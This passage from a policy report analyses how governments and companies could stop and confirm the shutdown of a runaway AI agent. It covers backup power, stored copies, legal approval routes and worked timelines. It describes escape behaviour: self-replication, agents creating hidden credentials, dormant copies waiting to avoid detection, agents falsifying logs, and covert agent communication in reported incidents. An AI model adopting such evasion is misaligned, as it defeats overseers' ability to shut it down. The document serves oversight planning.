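After a bombing, analysts usually begin with images of the damage. They then have to find out separately whether the machines have stopped and whether the AI system has stopped. A bomb may destroy one hall while servers in the next keep working. Cutting the power leaves no visible damage, so analysts may instead check whether the site still draws electricity from the grid. Two events in the United States show how misleading this check can be.

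At about 7:00 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects a high-voltage line against lightning failed in an area with many data centers. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes six voltage drops over 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power. About 1,260 megawatts of that load stayed off the grid for hours.

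The data centers' own equipment, not the utility, disconnected them from the grid and switched them to the kind of batteries and generators described earlier, much as it would if someone cut the line on purpose. Some sites also count disturbances. After a set number, typically three within a minute, they stay on backup power until a person reconnects them.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., reports that a power line in Northern Virginia failed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026. Data centers using about 3,800 megawatts left the grid in two waves and switched to backup generation. This was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, more than twice the size of the one in 2024.

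Grid operators saw demand from these sites fall sharply while backup systems kept the servers running. An official who had ordered a power cut and saw the same drop might wrongly report success to the president. These events show that backup power can run very large sites for hours at short notice. They do not show how long a data center could keep running after a deliberate cut, because the owners could reconnect whenever they chose.

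Analysts can look for the generators instead. Running diesel generators give off heat and exhaust, and they need fuel. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter for each kilowatt-hour, so a data center drawing 100 megawatts would need about 600,000 liters a day. That is 20 large tanker trucks, which analysts could count in satellite images or a police officer could count at the gate. A small site that needs one truck a week would be much harder to judge this way.

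Cutting power to many data centers at once also causes problems for everyone else on the grid. In the 2026 event, voltage and frequency jumped because power stations were suddenly producing too much. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the standards allow. A government planning to disconnect a hundred sites should expect the utility to do it in stages and add that time to the estimate.

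### Stored and waiting copies

An AI system may still be on the disks after every server in a building is turned off. A one-terabyte model fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and it can run again when someone restores the power or plugs the drive into suitable hardware. OpenAI, searching its own machines with its own staff, found and shut down a last saved version ten days after its first alert. A government searching other people's machines in several countries would probably need longer.

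Deleting the copies is not enough if the system has left itself a way back in. Colgan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates so many passwords and access keys that nobody has a complete list. A second copy could use any that still work. Damage assessment therefore has to include the accounts the system used, and the organizations it broke into have to replace their passwords even after the attack ends.

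The table lists observations that people might take for proof that the system has stopped.

| Observation | What it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The building has collapsed | The weapons hit it | The system runs in another building |
| The site draws no grid power | The grid connection is off | Generators are supplying the servers |
| The generators have stopped too | The servers are off | Copies remain on the disks |
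| No internet traffic leaves the site | This site has stopped taking part | Copies elsewhere carry on, or the site has a satellite link |
| The attack stops everywhere | The strike may have worked | Surviving copies are waiting |
| The logs show no activity | The system may have stopped | The system wrote the logs |

A longer silence is better evidence that a system is gone, but only if the system would otherwise have acted. Suppose a surviving copy has a 20 percent chance of revealing itself on any given day. The chance that it would stay unnoticed for ten days is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so ten quiet days would be fairly good evidence that it was gone. A copy that is deliberately waiting might have a daily chance close to zero, in which case ten quiet days would be almost no evidence. An estimate should therefore give one time for confirming that the attack has stopped, which may be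 only hours, and a separate, much longer time for confirming that the system is gone, which may have no definite end.

Companies can make confirmation faster by practicing it. Homeland Security News Wire describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The drill has to include agents working as a group, which is reasonable after July, since OpenAI's agents had communicated in ways that tests of single agents would have missed. A company that has run such a drill at least knows which connections to check, but the drill is less useful against a copy the company doesn't know about.

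### Signs that an identification is too weak

The evidence that officials need depends on what they plan to do with it. Disconnecting a server for five minutes does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so they can act on a good guess. Before they approve a bombing, any of these signs should make them hesitate:

- All the evidence comes from records that the attacker could have altered.
- Investigators found the address in a public registry, and the provider has not matched it to a machine.
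- The owner of the suspected machine has also reported a break-in, so the machine may be a relay.
- Nobody knows when someone last confirmed that the system was running there, or the system could have moved since then.
- Technicians disconnected the machine and the attack continued. Even if the machine belongs to the attacker, destroying it would not stop the attack.
- Analysts cannot say who else depends on the building.
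- Someone has recorded a doubt that nobody has answered.
- Officials feel surer than they did at the last meeting, although no new evidence has come in. The RAND players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive measures, and that uncertainty grows while investigators are still looking for the address.

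## Who must approve, and how long approval takes

Officials who have an address and good evidence still need permission to act. Whom they must ask depends mostly on where the machines are. For a data center in Virginia, they would start with the owner. In an allied country, they need permission from that country's government. The president must decide whether to strike a rival's territory, because a strike could start a war.

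### At home, with a willing owner

A company can switch off its own machines without anyone else's permission, so approval can take as little as one telephone call. Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a six-rung ladder, from the cheapest and most precise to the most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch for trouble | Developer, firm running the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
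| 2 | Disconnect from the network, cancel passwords | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| 4 | Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchange points | Officials miss one connection, or the law proves unsuitable |
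| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the system finds machines abroad |

The company that has to agree is the one that controls the switch, and Feldgoise and colleagues point out that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. When a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can stop them by restricting access. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several measures at once, and a different company may control each one.

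An owner may also hesitate because a shutdown costs money immediately and customers may sue. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, compares the problem to the OpenAI board's firing of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the authority to fire him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The comparison is loose because Altman was a person with allies, but an AI system that thousands of businesses depend on would also have defenders, who would object as soon as someone proposed shutting it down.

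Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the lower rungs might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, the system may have turned the developer's monitoring and passwords against it, or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people in charge. Because the four can share a cause, multiplying four small probabilities together does not show that the owner will almost certainly cooperate.

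### When the owner refuses

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped tomorrow and someone had to stop it by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They argue that officials may not find the machines and that backup power may keep them running. They also find several uncertainties about who has the authority, so the realistic way to compel an unwilling firm is through the courts.

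Existing emergency laws do not clearly cover a runaway program. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency, but Congress wrote that power to maintain the electricity supply. A 2015 amendment lets the secretary order measures to protect the grid itself once the president has declared a grid security emergency. An agent that attacks hospitals but not the grid fits neither provision well. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications during war or the threat of war, but nobody has tested whether that power covers a runaway program.

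A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if lawyers show that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The judge may need only an hour, but the lawyers first need sworn statements that connect the attack to particular machines. Once they have that evidence, getting the order probably takes half a day to two days, plus the time the firm takes to obey it.

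Courts can also authorize the government to act on other people's computers. In 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted intruders' software from hundreds of American mail servers without asking each owner first. The Justice Department announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws the intruders had used. Many owners had cleaned their own servers by then, so the six weeks are a poor measure of how fast a court can act in an urgent case.

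The claim that officials could not act lawfully applies only to cases in which the harm is serious but a company's lawyers would still expect to win. Colgan and colleagues assume a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and can't quickly set itself up elsewhere. They set aside a threat to civilization, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. An estimate for a disaster with thousands of deaths should therefore not add days for a court order.

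### Federal troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars federal troops from enforcing the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress allows it. Federal troops would need such an exception to push past a data center's guards. The act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, which is another reason to call them first.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act. A president can use it when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or without a request if rebellion or "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Before using troops this way, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home. The Act's wording fits people defending a data center much better than the software inside it. But courts have generally left this judgment to the president,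 who could sign the papers within hours.

In practice it has taken longer. Riots broke out in Los Angeles on April 29, 1992, and President George H. W. Bush invoked the act on May 1, at the governor's request. The order came two days after the first violence, even though everyone agreed on what was happening.

The law may not slow down a president who is willing to risk a lawsuit, though it does more to delay officials who worry about breaking it. In June 2025 President Trump sent Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles without invoking the Insurrection Act. Almost three months later, long after the troops had arrived, a federal judge ruled that the operation had broken the Posse Comitatus Act. An appeals court then put the ruling on hold.

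Pentagon rules on "immediate response" already let local commanders help civil authorities who ask, without waiting for approval from above, when the help would save lives or prevent great damage to property. The rules don't let commanders use force to compel civilians. With the owner's consent, a nearby base could therefore send engineers to the building the same hour, but it could not take the building by force.

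#### The British alternative

British ministers would need fewer steps. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and ordinary law is too slow or too weak. Such damage includes disruption of energy supplies and communications. The regulations can provide for confiscating or destroying property.

The monarch normally makes these regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations then lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Approval could therefore take hours, while American officials might need days. This estimate is uncertain because the government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it passed a separate law instead.

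### On an ally's soil

A government generally needs the host's consent to use force or police powers in another country, even if it has bases there. Asking the host to send its own police would usually be fastest. The host then has to go through the same steps with the owner and the courts, under its own law. This could plausibly take hours if the two governments' security services work together every day and the owner cooperates. Otherwise, days are more realistic.

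Agencies can argue at length over whether to consult other countries before an operation. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that before Operation Glowing Symphony, agencies had disagreed over whether to warn the countries whose servers Cyber Command would enter. Officials who favored a warning feared losing those countries' cooperation without one, while others feared a leak.

Allies can also respond differently to the same operation. When the United States planned to bomb Libya in April 1986, it asked Britain to let it use aircraft based there. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher agreed after a few days of messages. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, which lengthened the flight by about 1,300 miles in each direction. At the travel speed used earlier for strike fighters, about 900 kilometers an hour, such a detour adds more than two hours to the outbound flight.

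### On a rival's soil

As with a nuclear launch, the president can order a conventional strike without anyone else's consent. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally limits their use to 60 days without congressional approval. Neither rule delays the first strike. Many lawyers argue that the Constitution requires Congress to approve first, but presidents of both parties have ordered limited strikes without a vote.

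Three chemical attacks in Syria show roughly how long such decisions take. After each one, Western governments had to judge who was responsible and whether to strike, and the United States had forces within range.

| Attack | Who decided | Result | Time after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2013 | British Parliament; President Obama then turned to Congress | Parliament voted no, and Congress never voted on a strike | 8 days to the British vote |
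| April 4, 2017 | President Trump | American missile strike | Under 3 days |
| April 7, 2018 | The United States, Britain and France | Joint missile strike | Just over 6 days |

These times include investigation, planning and flight, so approval alone took less. The joint strike of 2018 took about twice as long as the American strike of 2017, plausibly because three governments had to agree on targets, though three cases can't prove this. The British government did not ask Parliament for approval in 2018, which probably prevented a longer delay.

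#### Whether the building is a lawful target

Under the law of war, attackers may target only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A data center that stores bank and hospital records is civilian, but the way it is used can make it a military objective. If it serves both armed forces and civilians, a strike is still unlawful when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Planners therefore need to know who else depends on the building before lawyers can finish their review.

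These rules assume a human opponent, but a program that nobody controls belongs to no army. A government that wanted to bomb the computers running it would probably claim self-defense and argue that the host state was unwilling or unable to stop the attack. The United States used this argument for its strikes on Islamic State in Syria from 2014, but many states have not accepted it. Making the argument also takes time, because the easiest way to show that a host is unwilling is to ask it to act and wait for the answer.

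#### Fear of retaliation

The discussion would probably focus more on the risk of retaliation than on the law. If the United States bombs a data center in a nuclear-armed country, that country may retaliate before it accepts the explanation. Before the 2017 strike, the United States warned Russian forces at the Syrian air base it was about to hit. A similar warning to a rival would give its government a chance to switch the machines off and make the strike unnecessary. But if that government had sent the agents on purpose, the warning would also give it time to prepare its air defenses.

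### Threatening sabotage in advance

Some strategists want states to settle part of the approval question before a crisis. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that each state would hold back because it expects this. The sabotage could range from spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to bombing data centers.

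The comparison with nuclear deterrence has drawn three main objections:

- **Rivals may not see the danger in time.** Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a better training method leaves nothing to photograph. Wrong guesses could lead to attacks on harmless projects.
- **Sabotage may not achieve much.** The target state can keep copies, spread its work over many sites or bury them, so an attack might cost it only weeks.
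- **The threat could start the war it is meant to prevent.** A state that expects its data centers to be bombed may strike first, and a nuclear power may treat such bombing as the start of a wider attack.

Supporters can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to deter, since even a moderate chance of losing an expensive project may make a government more careful. That answer is reasonable for states, but weaker when a government believes coming second would be worse than losing a few data centers.

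This kind of deterrence assumes an opponent that fears punishment. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a rogue AI would have different motivations and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful that strong defenses could deter a hostile system by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. This is more plausible than deterrence by punishment because it requires only that the system weighs its chances, but nobody has tested it on a system that had escaped.

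A threat of sabotage can influence the people who decide whether to build or release a system, but it does not shorten the response once the system is loose. The preparations behind the threat might shorten it, because planners who had studied a rival's data centers would already have their coordinates and perhaps access to their networks.

### Permission for a cyber operation

Cyber operations used to need a broad review in Washington. Under a 2012 presidential directive, operations likely to have significant consequences needed the president's specific approval. The argument over Glowing Symphony took place under those rules. In 2018 President Trump replaced them with a directive that lets the president delegate authority to the defense secretary, who can pass it down to Cyber Command. The armed services committees in Congress receive notice of sensitive operations within 48 hours after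 they take place.

A law passed the same year also authorizes the military to disrupt ongoing campaigns of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, but not by a runaway agent. If investigators first suspected China, commanders could prepare under that law and then have to find another legal authority when the culprit turned out to be software that no state controlled. Inside the United States, the FBI would normally act instead, with a warrant.

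The following times are rough estimates of how long officials take to give permission once they have good evidence. They exclude the time needed to get into a network or fly to a target.

| Situation | Who must agree | Time for approval |
|---|---|---|
| At home, owner willing | The owner | Minutes to hours |
| At home, owner refuses | A judge | Half a day to 2 days, longer if the firm resists |
| At home, federal troops | The president, preferably with the governor | Hours to 2 days |
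| Allied country | The host government, then the owner or a court | Hours to several days |
| Rival country, one strike | The president | Hours to 3 days |
| Rival country, joint strike or a vote | Several governments or a legislature | About a week, and possibly a refusal |
| Cyber operation under delegated authority | A commander or the defense secretary | Minutes to a day |
| Cyber operation without it | The president, after other agencies object | Days to months |

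In the fast attack described earlier, a court order that took a day would already use up all of the 22 hours left.

### Shutdown powers still waiting for a vote

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* to fill this gap. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop an AI system, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. California's state government has recommended a similar power.

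| | Lieu and Moran's bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | State officials |
| When | After a serious incident has occurred | On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| How the company can object | Asks for reconsideration within 48 hours or goes to a federal appeals court | Challenges it in court and can ask for a temporary injunction |
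| Effect of an objection | A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order | The order stands unless a court suspends it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 48 hours for critical incidents, instead of 15 days |

The federal bill requires the company to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out the order, but sets no fixed number of hours for compliance. The company must also keep the model's weights, which would preserve the evidence that investigators need. A company that defies the order risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For a firm with the bill's minimum revenue of $500 million a year from the technology, the maximum penalty for one day would equal about 15 days of that revenue.

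The earnings minimum creates a gap. The hypothetical medium-sized firm that Colgan and colleagues describe might earn too little from its agent for the bill to apply. The developer of the original model might earn enough but has no control over the agent. The secretary could close this gap by rule, because the bill allows yearly changes to the definitions.

A second gap is that the bill excludes incidents inside structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in such a test. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3; otherwise, supporters would have to reintroduce the bill.

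The Senate has moved no faster. In September, Stanciuc (2026) counted three AI bills there, none with a timetable for a vote (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Rand Paul then blocked an attempt to pass Kennedy's bill quickly, according to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026). That title is too strong, since blocking a fast procedure does not defeat a bill.

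Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring still considers the timing of any AI law uncertain because the president is a Republican (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). House members have formed an AI safety caucus meant to respond rapidly to incidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus would assess causes and inform Congress. It would have no power to order a shutdown.

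California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required some AI developers to be able to shut down their models. He ordered a new review on September 18, 2026, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), and presented its results two months later. The resulting plan would require officials to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and to lift the order once the danger has passed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and that the state has no power to issue such orders today.

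CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves, and that legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. Even with a new law, California would have trouble enforcing an order at a data center in Texas or Ireland.

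The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The bill would bring large data centers under regulation and let ministers direct regulated organizations to act against threats to national security. It is meant to protect essential services from hackers, so it is only partly equivalent to the American proposals.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals address who decides to stop a system but neglect how to stop it. They wrote in October, before California published its plan, which would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The federal bill also requires companies to maintain the ability to do so. The criticism still holds for the higher rungs, where the developer can't help and someone has to shut down a building or its network connections.

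### Langley, December 2023

Forces can be present and still lack clear permission to act. For 17 days in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where F-22 fighters are based. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation from October 2024, the drones came after dark, sometimes a dozen or more in a night. Some flew on toward the naval base at Norfolk.

Federal law at the time generally barred the military from shooting down drones near bases in the United States unless they posed an imminent threat, and watching a base did not count as one. Officials from several agencies discussed other options for two weeks, but jamming the drones' signals might have disrupted emergency calls and home internet connections nearby, and directed-energy weapons could have endangered airliners. The Air Force moved the F-22s to another base, and the flights ended before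 officials had agreed on how to stop them. The government had not publicly identified the operators when the Journal's account appeared.

At Langley, travel time was close to zero, but the approval process never concluded. Each agency could reasonably think that another had the authority, and every available measure had known drawbacks while the danger was uncertain. The base could have fired in self-defense if the drones had dropped bombs, so 17 days is much too long an estimate for the response to a destructive attack. The case is a better guide to the response to an AI agent that quietly occupies machines and has not yet hurt anyone. Congress widened the military's powers against drones two years after the incident.

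### Ways to shorten approval, and the false alarms they bring

#### Pre-delegated authority

After the September 11 shoot-down order reached commanders too late, the Pentagon authorized a few generals to order a hijacked airliner destroyed if there was no time to reach the president or the defense secretary. For AI incidents, an official on night duty might have standing permission to disconnect certain data centers once the victims and the provider both confirm the source.

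A person with delegated authority may use it wrongly when they have little time and poor information. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its captain was allowed to fire in self-defense, and his crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The airliner had taken off only about seven minutes earlier. An official who disconnects the wrong data center can reconnect it, so delegating that authority is much easier to justify than delegating the authority to fire missiles.

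#### Rehearsed options

Officials approve a plan faster when they have seen it before. Lawyers can review a draft court order in advance, and a host government can agree to a procedure without agreeing to any particular strike. This might reduce a day of discussion to an hour. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know that hospitals and food supplies can withstand it, so backup arrangements also speed up approval.

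Rehearsal causes few false alarms by itself, because a person still decides. The danger is that officials choose the plan they have practiced for an incident it doesn't suit. A team that has spent a year rehearsing how to isolate one cloud company may start by isolating it even when the evidence points elsewhere.

#### Circuit-breakers and graduated escalation

Gruetzemacher reserves automatic circuit-breakers for accidents because a hostile system could learn what level triggers them and stay just below it.

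Circuit breakers suit cases where a false alarm is easy to undo. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the main index falls by 7 percent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed the same day each time.

Escalation limits the harm from a false alarm because the first measures are mild, but it is slow. Suppose officials have four measures to try in order, and each takes three hours to authorize and one hour to show whether it worked. They would start the fourth after 15 hours. If they instead spent three hours at the start authorizing all four, with the option to stop at any point, they would start the fourth after six hours. The nine hours saved could decide the outcome in a fast attack, but officials would have to approve the harshest measure at the start, when they had the least information.

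#### Automated decisions

OpenAI has said that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such procedures would not wait for a person's approval. In July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the test runs, and an automatic procedure could have saved most of that time.

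How many false alarms this would bring depends on scale. Suppose monitors watch 2,000 large AI systems, and each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a false alarm on any day:

2,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 73 false shutdowns a year

If a shutdown required two independent monitors to agree, and each had the same error rate, there would be less than one false shutdown in a century. But the system would also miss more real incidents, because if each monitor catches 90 percent of them, the two would agree on only 81 percent. Two monitors built on the same AI model would probably make the same mistakes, so the actual number of false shutdowns would be higher.

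Attackers could also exploit an automatic shutdown. Someone who learned what triggers it could imitate a runaway agent and cut off a hospital's software without breaking into the hospital. Automatic shutdowns are therefore easiest to justify inside a company's own test network, where a mistaken one wastes a few hours of computing.

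## Adding up the times: three worked cases

Some companies may soon let software stop their AI systems automatically, but most responses will still go through all six steps. The three invented cases here involve a domestic data center whose operator wants to help, a data center in a rival state, and twelve copies of an AI system at four cloud providers in six countries.

Each step has a low, middle and high estimate in hours. D (documented) means a real event or a published standard gives about that time for a similar step. A (assumed) means the figure is a guess made for the example. Even the D figures are only a guide, because they come from other situations. The strike times come from "Air and missile strikes: from order to impact" and the approval times from "Who must approve, and how long approval takes".

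Adding up the most likely time for each task usually gives too short a total. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), illustrates this with the construction of a house. Hanging the drywall most likely takes four days but could take three or six, and the other tasks have similar ranges. A schedule with one duration for each task put the finish at February 10. When GAO simulated the work thousands of times, the house was finished by then in only about 7 percent of runs, and the expected finish date was February 25.

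Estimates for an AI incident are even more skewed toward long times, because detecting an attack can take months and can't happen before the attack starts. Each case therefore also includes an average, (low + middle + high) ÷ 3, which is the mean of the triangular distribution GAO used.

### How fast the system could copy itself

Suppose the system's weights take up one terabyte, and it has a connection of 10 gigabits per second:

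8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

This is only the transfer time. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured 30 to 60 minutes for each working copy and 2 hours 41 minutes for a chain of three across continents, on weakly defended machines they had chosen in advance. Their simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, but it assumes an endless supply of such machines. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers call that number an upper limit.

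A data center can make copying model weights much slower by capping how much data may leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that thieves can't take more than the cap allows, however they attack. Text compresses much better than model weights, so an operator can set a tight cap and still send users their answers. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying one terabyte would take 100 days. A cap doesn't help if the weights are already available elsewhere, and it doesn't stop the system from sending short commands to machines it has hijacked.

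The cases use three spread times, all counted from the first harmful act: 13 minutes for a bare copy, 24 hours for a threat moving at roughly the pace of the Hugging Face attack, and 42 days for one that needs physical work.

### A data center at home with a willing operator

An AI agent in a domestic data center breaks into hospital networks. The operator will switch off any server that investigators identify, but the investigators must first trace the attack to the data center. The operator's night shift can respond faster than any other suitable force.

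| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 A | 48 D | 216 D |
| Identify | 1 A | 12 A | 168 D |
| Approve | 0.5 A | 5.5 D | 12 A |
| Launch | 0.5 A | 0.5 A | 2 D |
| Travel | 0 A | 0 A | 1 A |
| **Time to impact** | **3** | **66** | **399** |
| Confirm | 1 A | 96 D | 240 D |
| **Total** | **4** | **162** | **639** |

Most of the documented figures come from the summer of 2026. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within two days, and OpenAI took nine days to recognize that agents had taken over its internal server. About a week after Hugging Face's discovery, a comparison of stolen credentials identified the source. The 5.5 hours run from OpenAI's alert on July 19 until responders began stopping the tests. Some of that time went into investigation, so the middle column counts a little of it twice.

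The two hours for the launch step are based on a 2021 fire at the French cloud company OVHcloud in Strasbourg. According to TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*, technicians from the electricity company needed that long to cut the power, in a building that had no electrical cutoff. An operator can find and fix a missing cutoff long before a crisis.

Confirmation takes longer than the shutdown because stopping a program leaves its accounts and files behind. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used to exchange messages. The middle figure, four days, runs from the company's July 19 alert to the shutdown of the model family, and the high figure, ten days, runs from the same alert to the shutdown of the family's last saved version.

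In the middle column, noticing the attack takes 48 of the 66 hours. If people noticed it in half the time, the operator would switch off the servers after 42 hours, still 18 hours too late for a spread time of 24 hours. With the other steps unchanged, somebody would have to notice the attack within six hours to stop it in time. Halving the launch step instead would save 15 minutes. The average time to impact is 156 hours, more than twice the middle figure, because of the long delays in the high column.

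#### Would soldiers be faster?

Troops would depend on the same investigators to find the address, so the comparison starts once it is known. The National Guard's readiness times come from the published standard for its state reaction forces.

| After identification | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator switches off the servers** | **1** | **6** | **15** |
| Governor approves sending the Guard | 1 A | 6 A | 24 A |
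| Guard members assemble | 8 D | 12 D | 24 D |
| They drive to the site | 1 A | 2 A | 6 A |
| An engineer cuts the power | 0.5 A | 0.5 A | 2 D |
| **Guard, total** | **10.5** | **20.5** | **56** |

The operator is faster in every column. An air strike would take about five hours of planning and arming and one hour of flight (both assumed), so it would match the operator's middle time only if the president approved it instantly. It would also destroy other customers' machines and much of the evidence.

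A governor might still alert the Guard while someone telephones the operator, in case the staff can't get into their own control room. Firefighters could be quicker than the Guard. After the fire department cut the power at an Amazon site in the Gulf in March 2026, the company had to wait for permission to restore it, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A fire department can evidently keep a site's power off after cutting it, though it would need a legal reason to do so without a fire.

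### A data center in a rival state

The agent now runs in a data center in a rival state, whose government denies that anything is wrong. A cyber unit is the fastest suitable force if it already has access to the building's network. Planners can't count on having that access, so the table is based on cruise missiles fired from a ship.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 A | 48 D | 216 D |
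| Identify | 24 A | 168 D | 720 A |
| Approve | 4 A | 72 D | 144 D |
| Launch | 2 D | 4 D | 10 D |
| Travel | 1 A | 2 D | 62 A |
| **Time to impact** | **32** | **294** | **1,152** |
| Confirm | 6 A | 36 D | 4,752 D |
| **Total** | **38** | **330** | **5,904** |

The approval times come from the 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria. They include some time for investigation and flight, so they are probably a little long for approval alone. The middle figure for identification is probably too short, because the two companies helped each other in July and a rival state would not help. The launch times come from the missiles kept ready for Osama bin Laden and from the opening of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In the high column, the ship starts 3,000 kilometers out of range and sails for 60 hours before it can fire. The average time to impact is 493 hours, or nearly three weeks.

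A real case provides a rough check on the middle column's total of just over 12 days. In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at bin Laden's camps 13 days after the embassy bombings. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 6* reports that the president made his decision in the early morning of August 20, after his advisers concluded that the evidence was strong enough. The United States launched the missiles that same day, so nearly all of the 13 days passed before the order. The 2017 strike on Syria took less than three days, which is closer to the low column, so the wide range seems reasonable.

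Identification takes 168 of the 294 hours, more than half the total. Halving it cuts the time to impact to 210 hours, or just under nine days. Identification would then take 84 hours and approval 72, so a government that had already paid for better tracing would gain almost as much from faster approval as from even faster identification. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* warns planners against focusing only on the tasks that determine the finish date in the initial schedule, because any task may end up determining it.

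The choice of weapon matters much less. A missile that flies twice as fast would save one hour. A cyber unit with access could save up to six hours on launch and travel, but it would save more on approval if a commander already had delegated authority. Assuming one day for approval and one hour for the operation, the time to impact would be 241 hours, about two days less than with missiles.

If the ship sailed while investigators worked, the total time would fall by four hours in the middle column and 70 hours in the high column. This would help only if the navy knew early which coast the target was near.

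Even in the low column, the missiles land eight hours after a threat with a 24-hour spread time has moved beyond their reach. In the middle column, they land more than 11 days too late. A strike that late could help only if the copies elsewhere still depended on this building.

#### When would anyone know that it had worked?

Two of the confirmation times come from Amazon's experience in the Gulf. The middle figure is the 36 hours Amazon took to publicly name drones as the cause of the damage. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that the company initially expected recovery to take at least a day.

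The high figure is 198 days, from the first strike to September 15, when Amazon announced that it could not restore some of the data, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Amazon may have known earlier, and the continuing war slowed its work. But Amazon owned the buildings and could send engineers inside, while a government that had bombed a rival's data center would have to judge from outside whether the disks were readable.

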